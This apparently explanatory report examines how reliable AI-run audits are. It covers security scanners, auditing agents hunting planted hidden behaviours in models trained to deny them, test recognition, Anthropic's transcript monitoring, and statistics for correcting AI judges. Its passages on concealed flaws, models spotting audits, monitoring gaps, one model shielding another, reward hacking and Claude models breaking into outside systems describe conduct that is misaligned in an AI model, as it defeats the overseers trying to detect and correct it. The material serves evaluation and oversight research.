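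Stenberg still considers the scanner's reports high quality, but thinks the scanner labels far too many findings as vulnerabilities. The reports came with programs that reproduce the problem and often with a suggested patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, though most fixes still required human work. He also complains that AI reports run to hundreds of lines, however simple the problem.

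In earlier years, maintainers complained about a flood of worthless AI reports, many of them about bugs that didn't exist. Stenberg says this ended at curl in the spring of 2026. Most reports are now correct, but there are too many of them. At the time of his account, 11 bugs from the November batch were still unfixed, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

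### Findings that a company can trace through its own code

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had a better experience using Mythos on more than fifty of its own code repositories. According to Anthropic's May update, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. This isn't an independent check, because Cloudflare is a partner in Project Glasswing and judged the findings itself. The comparison with human testers also comes without numbers.

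Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also reports that models asked to find bugs will list some whether or not the code has any, and that they hedge most of their findings with words like "potentially". Mythos produced fewer such findings than earlier models, mainly because it can write and run a program that triggers the suspected bug. Epoch AI, which reviewed the public evidence in June, likewise concluded that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors and was better at judging severity.

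Cloudflare uses a second agent to check the first one's findings. The first is set to over-report so that it misses less, and the second tries to disprove each finding. The second agent has a different prompt, uses a different model and can't add findings of its own. Cloudflare reports that it catches much of the noise that the first agent would miss when checking its own work. That fits the experiments on self-review, but Cloudflare changed the prompt, the model and the task together and published no error rates, so it is unclear which change helped.

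The reliability of an audit also depends on the type of bug. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors while the program runs, so an AI doesn't have to rely on its own judgment to confirm them. All 112 memory errors that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, reported to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. The May audit of curl found no memory errors, so its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities must have been of other kinds. Tools like AddressSanitizer are little help with those, and whether they are real vulnerabilities may depend on how the program is documented to behave.

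A bug that causes a crash isn't necessarily severe, though. One bug Mythos found in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, had gone unnoticed for 16 years and let an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider it critical, because it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

The most useful part of Cloudflare's system for judging severity is probably a later stage, which traces whether outside input can reach the faulty code. Cloudflare considers this stage the most important, and found that models do better when they answer "Is this code buggy?" and "Can an attacker reach the bug?" separately. The answer to the second question is at least part of what separated the 36 bugs in curl from the five vulnerabilities. Cloudflare could answer it by searching the programs that use its shared code, because it owns them. curl's maintainers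 can't do the same, because most of the programs that use their library belong to people who have never told them about it.

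## AI systems auditing the behaviour of other AI systems

No simple test can settle whether a model flatters its users or would sabotage a project given the chance, the way running a program can settle a doubtful bug report. The behaviour may appear only with certain people or in certain jobs, and the model may behave better when it notices a test. To measure how well AI auditors do this work, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and check whether the auditor identifies it. With ordinary models, they can have people label the same conversations that an AI has scored. Human labels can show that the AI misread a conversation, but they can't reveal a flaw that never came up in it.

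### How an automated audit works

Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, for example to find out whether a model hides its mistakes from a manager. An auditor model then invents a situation for the model under test, called the target. It might tell the target that it handles a company's invoices, give it an imaginary payment tool and make up the tool's replies. Anthropic says the auditor can also rewind the conversation to try something else, or write the first words of the target's answer. A judge model then scores the transcripts so that researchers can start with the most worrying ones. According to IT Brief Australia, Petri covers a broad range of behaviours, while Bloom, another Anthropic tool, examines specific behaviours in more depth.

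Suppose the target pays an invoice twice and doesn't mention it, and the judge reports concealment. The finding is false if the target never noticed the second payment, perhaps because the auditor's made-up replies contradicted each other. Even if the target did hide the mistake, it may do so only in this odd situation and never in real use. If the auditor never creates a situation in which the target could hide a mistake, the audit won't find concealment, however good the judge is.

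### Three auditing agents from 2025

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tests of three agents on models with known flaws. One agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The figure also doesn't show how many of the agent's reports were false.

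Another agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to. The other 12% can produce false findings that no judge can correct, because a model may score badly on a test of the wrong thing.

The third agent investigates a model more freely, using chat, data analysis and tools that look inside the model. It succeeded in 13% of its attempts at an auditing game, a much lower rate than the other two, according to an unofficial summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The three percentages can't be used to rank the agents because they measure different tasks, and explaining what is wrong with a model is harder than provoking bad behaviour.

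### Fifty-six models with a hidden flaw

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), followed in March 2026. It planted 14 behaviours, including deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and a secret political loyalty, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, some models were trained on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown it.

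When asked, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in about 51% of cases, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The team therefore trained all of them not to confess, in two ways. The more effective way, which also penalised confessions, reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions, the team produced 56 models.

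The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, kept notes and then listed up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decided whether any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in total.

| Tools given to the auditor in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
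|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of what the target thinks a user would write | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the auditor's side has written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best sets of tools, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the answers at once. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting.

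In one planted behaviour, the target gave Anthropic's researchers only enthusiastic praise and treated everyone else normally. An auditor that doesn't claim to work at Anthropic will never see this. But when the helper had the target write messages as if it were a user, some began by mentioning a job at Anthropic. The auditor sent those messages back to the target, got effusive answers and worked out the pattern.

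The auditor also missed behaviours after seeing evidence of them, because it dismissed the evidence as an unimportant quirk. OverclaimBench's file reviewers likewise failed to report some errors they had in front of them.

Petri scored low partly because most of its seeds offer the target a chance to commit sabotage, while few of the planted behaviours involve sabotage. It did better than ordinary chat on some behaviours. The auditor identified deference to users in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's summaries and in 17 without them. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. A developer who uses only one tool can therefore miss behaviours that another would have caught.

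The auditor's success depended as much on how the flaw was trained into the model as on the tools. With the best set of tools, it identified the behaviour in 83% to 87% of audits of models trained on documents. The tools brought modest gains on models trained on conversations, and these largely disappeared when the team had also used the stronger training against confessions. It's unclear which kind of model is more like one that picks up a flaw by accident, so the 58% average is a poor predictor of how often an audit would catch an accidental flaw.

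The auditor was a small model from 2025, and current models may do better. On the other hand, the team designed the tools using 12 of the 56 models, which may have made the tools look slightly better than they are. In the test, a Claude model audited versions of Llama, so the results can't show whether Claude is worse at finding flaws in Claude.

### What a success rate leaves out

These success rates ignore wrong guesses, so an audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts the same as an audit that makes only one guess and gets it right. If every audit listed ten guesses and each successful audit got exactly one right, about 94% of the guesses would be counted as wrong even at a success rate of 58%. Some of those might describe real traits that the training produced by accident, so 94% isn't an estimate of the false-positive share. But a developer who received the ten guesses as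 findings would still have a lot of checking to do.

All 56 models in AuditBench also have a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't show how often the auditor would report a flaw in a sound model, or how many of its correct answers were guesses. An auditor that always listed the same ten common faults, without questioning the target, would be right whenever the planted behaviour was on its list. If the list included five of the 14 planted behaviours, it would succeed 36% of the time, about as often as the real auditor did using ordinary chat.

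The real auditor probably did much better than guessing, since its success at finding a given behaviour changed with the tools it had. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are also easy to observe because they appear in nearly every answer. Still, running the same auditor on an unaltered Llama model would require few resources, and comparing the two sets of guesses would show how much the investigation adds.

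The tool meant to make targets more honest sometimes led them to give answers that suggested a nonexistent fault, and auditors spent their time pursuing it. This is probably why auditors with that tool did worse than auditors with no extra tool.

### Targets that can recognise a test

An audit can also fail because the target recognises that it is being audited. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri's transcripts with real coding sessions, using a measure called the realism win rate. In audits of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score, Petri's transcripts had a win rate of only 4.6%. If each comparison is a choice between an audit and a real session, a rate of 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

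The researchers then gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and code. This raised the win rate to 32.8%. The targets' cheating rate didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring. If the targets had been cheating less because the audits looked fake, more realistic audits should have caught more cheating. But even the improved audits were still fairly easy to recognise, and the result covers only one kind of misconduct.

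### Why developers use AI to read transcripts

Developers' main argument for AI auditors is that people can't do the work. Anthropic's researchers explained in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that human audits take a long time and are hard to validate. Validation is hard because a company can hardly ask human experts to repeat an audit thousands of times on models with known flaws, which is how Sheshadri's team measured its AI auditor.

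There is too much material for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, that review would take about 380 people a year.

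An AI search had already failed once in the same investigation. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident. The problem seems to have been incomplete coverage.

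The larger scan found the four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is some evidence that it works, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it ran the scan. Claude didn't review the 472 million transcripts that the first stage filtered out, so the result also depends on that simpler filter.

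Here, Claude was reading transcripts of other Claude models. Self-attribution bias is probably a small problem, since the transcripts are presented as material to review rather than as the auditor's own work. A blind spot that both models share would be harder to avoid. A model could in principle also protect another deliberately, and its report would look the same as one from an auditor that had found no problems.

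Daily monitoring relies on AI even more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in September, one automated system checks the actions of the company's AI agents before they take effect. In August it stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

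So people see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, the ones the system rates most urgent. Their verdicts can show how often these flags are false, but not how often the other 99,950 are. Anthropic's vulnerability programme has the same difficulty. If just one in a thousand of those 99,950 flags were a real problem, people would never see about 100 real problems a week. Including some randomly chosen transcripts among the 50 would be an easy way to estimate how often the other flags are false.

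### Claude's ratings of its own share of research

Anthropic also uses Claude to estimate how much of its research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes this estimate as one of three figures that would let the public follow AI development. The other two concern the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company worries that AI will move from collaborating on research to making the important decisions, such as what to study next.

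To produce the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

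By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

The 26% depends on where the rater draws the line between collaborating and leading, and about 64% of the work is in the category just below that line. If the rater mistakes one in ten real collaborations for work that Claude led, and makes no errors in the other direction, about seven of the 26 percentage points are wrong. Such errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, because a rater that often made them should have done so then too, when it rated less than 1% of the work as led by Claude. This assumes that Anthropic used the same method both times and that February had a fair number of borderline cases.

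Using a separate model as the rater keeps the researching model from grading its own notes. It doesn't help if both models make the same mistake, such as treating a long piece of work by Claude as more important than the short instruction that decided its direction. It isn't obvious which way any bias would run, because a high figure makes the models look capable but also suggests that the company is losing control of its research.

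The best way to validate the ratings is for people who did the work to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. In September, Anthropic was still planning outside checks. It said it would bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, partly so that they could monitor these figures.

METR has since looked at the same question with extensive access to internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic, which could redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. METR also writes that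 much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's risk report

All these tools contribute to the judgment of whether the models are safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, is low. According to the report, the models probably can't do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, partly because Anthropic's tests haven't found any, and that monitoring would probably catch or limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

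METR's first review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

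They doubted the monitoring in particular, because examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made it look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The report itself concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find than expected. In AuditBench, auditors regularly missed behaviours that depended on the situation, which makes both concerns more concrete.

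METR's reason for agreeing affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because good audits found nothing, it may stay low as models improve. But the risk has to be reassessed for each new model if it is low because the models aren't capable enough, and better models may also be better at hiding things from the same audits.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to redact their text or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. METR's access has since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't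 veto their risk analysis.

With more data, METR again agreed that the risk was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research speeding up beyond human control (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may well find gaps in the argument, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Claude has a hidden flaw. The models that Sheshadri's team had trained most strongly against confessing all had a hidden flaw, and they admitted it only 1% or 2% of the time.

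## How to check an AI audit against the truth

When one model reviews another's audit, as Claude did with Anthropic's misalignment assessment, its review may also be wrong. To learn whether an audit is right, someone has to compare it with test results, logs, the judgment of qualified people, or errors whose location they already know. Doing the easiest checks first leaves fewer findings for people to judge, and definitions are of little use if people write them after seeing the results.

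### Fix the definitions first

The checker starts by writing down what counts as a true finding. The November reports to curl were 91% right under one definition and 11% right under another, so anyone who chooses the definition afterwards can determine the result. The definition should cover awkward cases such as duplicates, real bugs that nobody will fix, and real problems attributed to the wrong cause.

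*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* offers a usable model for checking an audit. In that study, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of scientific papers. They counted a criticism as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then rated the significance of the correct criticisms only, on three levels, so a false but alarming criticism never got a significance rating.

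Each severity level needs a definition and an example. One level should cover real problems that don't deserve a rating, or cases like curl's 36 ordinary bugs will drop out of the comparison. A few levels are enough, because people disagree about severity. When two scientists judged the same criticisms independently, they agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases but on significance in only 59.9%, so an AI that disagrees with one person about severity isn't necessarily wrong. Because most of the criticisms were correct, the published agreement statistics imply that two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time.

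Definitions don't test any of the reviewer's claims, but every later step depends on them.

### Run whatever can be run

The next step is to test findings by machine. A developer can connect the payments program to a simulated bank that replies slowly, and see whether the program sends the refund twice. To check findings about papers, Zubeldia and colleagues used computer algebra for equations, short programs for numbers, and the cited papers for citations.

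These tests show whether the problem exists, and sometimes whether the reviewer identified the right cause. If a longer time limit in the configuration file stops the double refund, the fault probably isn't in line 88. The tests rarely show how serious a problem is, since a real crash can be harmless.

A test can also mislead. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search by AI agents for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. One agent's program seemed to confirm that wolfSSL, an encryption library, leaked secret data, but the program had only detected a value it had computed itself. A good test should therefore give a different result on a version without the alleged fault. Failing to reproduce a problem is weaker evidence than reproducing it, because the tester may not have found the right input.

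### Compare coverage claims with the log

A program can use a log of the audit to list the text that the reviewer and its subagents received, then compare that list with what the reviewer says it read. OverclaimBench's one-line standard is too lenient for a real audit, so the program should count all the lines. The log should come from the system that runs the agent, since an agent may tamper with a log it can edit.

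Comparing the report with the log also works for other claims about effort. If the reviewer reports that it recalculated all 60 numbers in a paper, the log should contain 60 calculations. Anything the reviewer didn't open counts as unaudited, whatever the report says. The log can't show whether the reviewer noticed a fault in the text it received.

### Let people judge a random sample

No program can settle every finding, and having people judge all of them is usually too expensive. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on their judgments, or about seven minutes each. At that speed, judging 30 findings from each of six lenses would take about 22 hours. Security findings can take much longer.

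The checker has to choose findings at random, because those at the top of a report may be more or less reliable than the rest. But a simple random sample of 60 findings might contain only two about mathematics, which is too few to show whether most of the mathematics findings are false. The checker therefore samples each lens separately, covers every severity level, and includes all the critical findings if there are only a few.

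The people who judge the sample shouldn't see the AI's severity or confidence ratings, which could influence their own. Someone else has to remove the ratings first, along with words such as "critical" in the description. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 chatbot responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or an AI judge's. Where the two experts agreed, the AI judge matched them in 84% to 96% of cases for most types of label. A single average would have hidden its weakness on one type with four possible answers, where it matched them in only 44.9% of cases. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four answers into two.

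Human verdicts show what share of the AI's findings were false positives, whether the AI named the right type of problem, and whether it overstated the problem's severity. Grouping the findings by the AI's stated confidence shows whether that confidence matches how often it is right. If the AI stated 90% confidence in each of 30 findings, people should confirm about 27. If they confirm only 20, bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall.

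If people check the same number of findings from each category of an audit, but the categories differ in size, the results need to be weighted by category size. Suppose an audit has 40 mathematics findings and 160 citation findings. People judge 20 of each, and find that 12 of the mathematics findings and one of the citation findings are false. Citations make up four fifths of the audit, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 13 out of 40, or about a third. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used a similar sample, deliberately spread over low and high scores from an AI judge, to test whether clinically trained raters agreed with the AI, and warned that the sample wasn't meant for estimating how common each score was.

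### What a clean sample proves

If people check 30 random findings from a lens and all are true, the false-positive share could still be almost 10%. Suppose a fraction *f* of the findings are false. In a long list, the chance that *n* random findings are all true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

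| Findings checked, all true | 95% upper bound on the false-positive share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The shortcut 3/*n* gives 10% for 30 checks, which is close enough, but its results are too high for very small samples. The bound applies to each lens separately. Someone who checks five findings from each of six lenses and finds no errors has 30 clean checks, yet any one lens could still have a false-positive share of 45%.

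A short list allows a stronger conclusion. If a lens has only 50 findings and all 30 of those checked prove true, then with 95% confidence at most three of the 50 (6%) are false. The uncertainty remains large when some findings prove false. Three false findings among 30 checked from a long list give an estimated false rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%.

This check assumes that the adjudicators are right. If they carelessly accept every finding in the sample, a bad audit will look accurate. The organiser can measure this carelessness by mixing in findings that a test has already refuted and counting how many the adjudicators accept.

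### Plant errors to estimate what the audit missed

Checking a sample of findings, however carefully, can't show which errors the reviewer failed to report. People could look for those errors by rereading the material the reviewer passed, but this is slow when few errors remain. In the earlier example of 1,000 functions, 4 of the 935 that passed were defective, so a person would have to reread about 230 functions for each defect found.

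Planting errors is quicker. The same reviewer should examine the copies with planted errors, with the same prompt as before. Each copy should contain only a few errors, so that it still resembles ordinary work. The errors should cover every lens and include deletions like those that every reviewer missed in Litvak's test.

Suppose the reviewer finds 24 of 30 planted errors, a detection rate of 80%, and reports 40 real errors in the original. If it finds real errors at the same rate, the original contained about 40 / 0.8 = 50, and the reviewer missed about ten. But the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 61% to 92%, so it may have missed from about 3 to 25.

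The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find, the reviewer has missed more real errors than estimated. Planting errors also can't reveal a type of problem that nobody thought to plant.

### Correcting the verdicts of an AI judge

A checker with thousands of findings may want an AI judge to sort them into true and false. The judge will make mistakes, but if its error rates are known, the checker can correct the number of findings counted as true. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation.

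The judge's sensitivity is the fraction of true findings that it accepts. Its specificity is the fraction of false findings that it rejects. Let θ be the fraction of findings that are really true and *p* the fraction that the judge accepts. The accepted findings are a mixture of true ones and wrongly accepted false ones:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

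Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, and accepts 80% of 1,000 findings. Then θ, the share of findings that are true, is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. The judge accepted 691 of the 727 true findings and 109 of the 273 false ones, 800 in total. So about 27% of the findings are false positives, though the judge rejected only 20%.

The correction matters most when the judge is counting something rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 judged whether the two review comments in each of 65,704 pairs made the same criticism. In a test against human labels, it had wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that differed. Since only about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers really matched, their overlap would have looked almost twice as large without the correction.

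### How many human verdicts the correction needs

The checker has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, which consists of findings that people have judged as well. Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in the variance of the estimate:

Var(θ) ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *q*₁ is the sensitivity, *q*₀ the specificity and *n* the number of findings the AI judged. The calibration set contains *m*₁ true findings and *m*₀ false ones. With 20 of each, the 73% in the example has a margin of error of 17 percentage points, and with 100 of each, 9 points. If the AI judged a million more findings, the 17-point margin would shrink by less than one point, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 human verdicts. The uncorrected 80% would look precise, with a margin of only 2.5 points,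 but that range would not include the right answer.

The checker could instead have asked only people to judge 200 random findings, with a margin of error of 6 points. For the same human effort, adding an AI judge gives a more precise estimate only if the judge is quite accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that both must be above about 85% in the most favourable case, when half of the findings are true, and above about 93% when nine in ten are true. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

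Using the AI to refine a human estimate often makes more sense. In prediction-powered inference, people judge a random sample of the findings, the AI judges the whole list, and the checker adjusts the human estimate using the difference between the AI's acceptance rates on the list and on the sample. For example, suppose people confirm 70 of 100 sampled findings, while the AI accepts 78 of those 100 and 80% of the whole list. The sample was then probably slightly worse than the list, so the estimate rises to about 71%. If the AI is a poor judge, the method gives its verdicts little weight. The human sample must come from the audit itself, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula also works with a calibration set from elsewhere if the judge's error rates are the same there.

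### When the judge's error rates differ by lens

The judge's error rates may well differ between subjects. Suppose the calibration set contained mostly citation findings, and the judge accepted 95% of the true findings in it and rejected 60% of the false ones. In mathematics, it also accepts 95% of true findings but rejects only 30% of false ones. If it accepts 80% of all the mathematics findings, the share that are actually true is (0.80 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) = 40%. A checker who used the error rates from the calibration set would get 73%.

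The closest evidence comes from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), in which AI judges marked exam answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. Prediction-powered inference, with a separate calibration set for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

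The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's biology answers than the others. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 0 for a judge that guesses at random. It was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and 0.40 for Gemma's mathematics answers. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies every error in the calibration.

A checker should measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each lens and publish them with their intervals. If the two add up to almost 1, the correction formula's denominator is close to zero, and people have to judge the findings from that lens instead. An impossible result is also a warning sign. A judge with a specificity of 0.60 should accept at least 40% of any large set of findings. If it accepts only 35%, the formula estimates that −9% of the findings are correct, so the judge's real error rates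 probably differ from the measured ones.

Error rates can also change when a developer updates the model. Sunkavalli tested a simple check for this by having the new version grade the same 20 essays as the old one, which detected four of five version changes. Averaging several scores from the same model made the result more stable but no more accurate.

### Why more AI reviewers need not help

Agents in Agarwal's search also examined OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and reported that its module for encrypted messages had a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. Such a flaw lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending the program many altered versions of it and watching how the program responds to each. Agarwal wrote in April 2026 that more than 80 agents had unanimously endorsed the finding. In the paper's more detailed account, the campaign used more than 80 agents, and ten dedicated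 reviewers unanimously confirmed the flaw.

The flaw the agents reported in OpenSSL did not exist. They had assumed that the program extracts the real decryption key from any message with valid padding, and so behaves differently than it does with invalid padding. This is true only of the original message. An altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key, so decryption fails just as it does with invalid padding, and the attacker learns nothing. A separate agent with no knowledge of the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding.

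A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewers wrongly accept fractions *a* and *b* of the false findings, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the fraction that both accept is

*ab* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

If each accepts 10% of the false findings and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

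For larger panels, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how many independent votes *k* judges are worth as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

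Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, and a panel of models might do better on audit findings with a clear answer. But models also shared errors on the exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

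Shared errors may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. Part of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since those that strong models still get wrong probably include many with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

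### Adversarial review

In adversarial review, some agents try to disprove a finding. Agarwal developed such a procedure during the search and added a compulsory test after the OpenSSL failure. Some of the attacking agents see only the claim, so the reasoning behind it can't persuade them. The procedure rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidate findings. Four flaws from the search received CVE numbers, and maintainers merged other fixes. The search cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's labour.

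The rejected findings may include real ones, so the 79% doesn't measure accuracy. In lcms2, a colour-management library, the agents unanimously rejected an overflow because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 MB. Agarwal had the finding reconsidered, and another agent found a way to trigger the overflow with 4.8 KB. The overflow became one of the four CVEs. Anyone checking an audit should therefore include rejected findings in the sample that humans review. Agarwal didn't test the parts of the procedure separately, so it's unclear how much the arguments between agents added to the tests.

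Adversarial review is probably worth its low cost as a filter before human checking. It may also help correct inflated severity ratings, since the attacking agents lowered the rating in eight of nine cases that Agarwal measured, though nobody has shown that the lower ratings were right.

### Panels from several model families

Agarwal's last stage used a critic from a different developer. It rejected about five findings that had passed the earlier stages, and in one project it found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved. The numbers are small, but without this critic the mistakes might have reached maintainers.

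Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

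Their formula shows why the gain is small. If two reviewers each accept 10% of false findings, lowering the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with one that accepts only 5% reduces that share to 2.9%. The second reviewer's accuracy can therefore matter more than who developed it.

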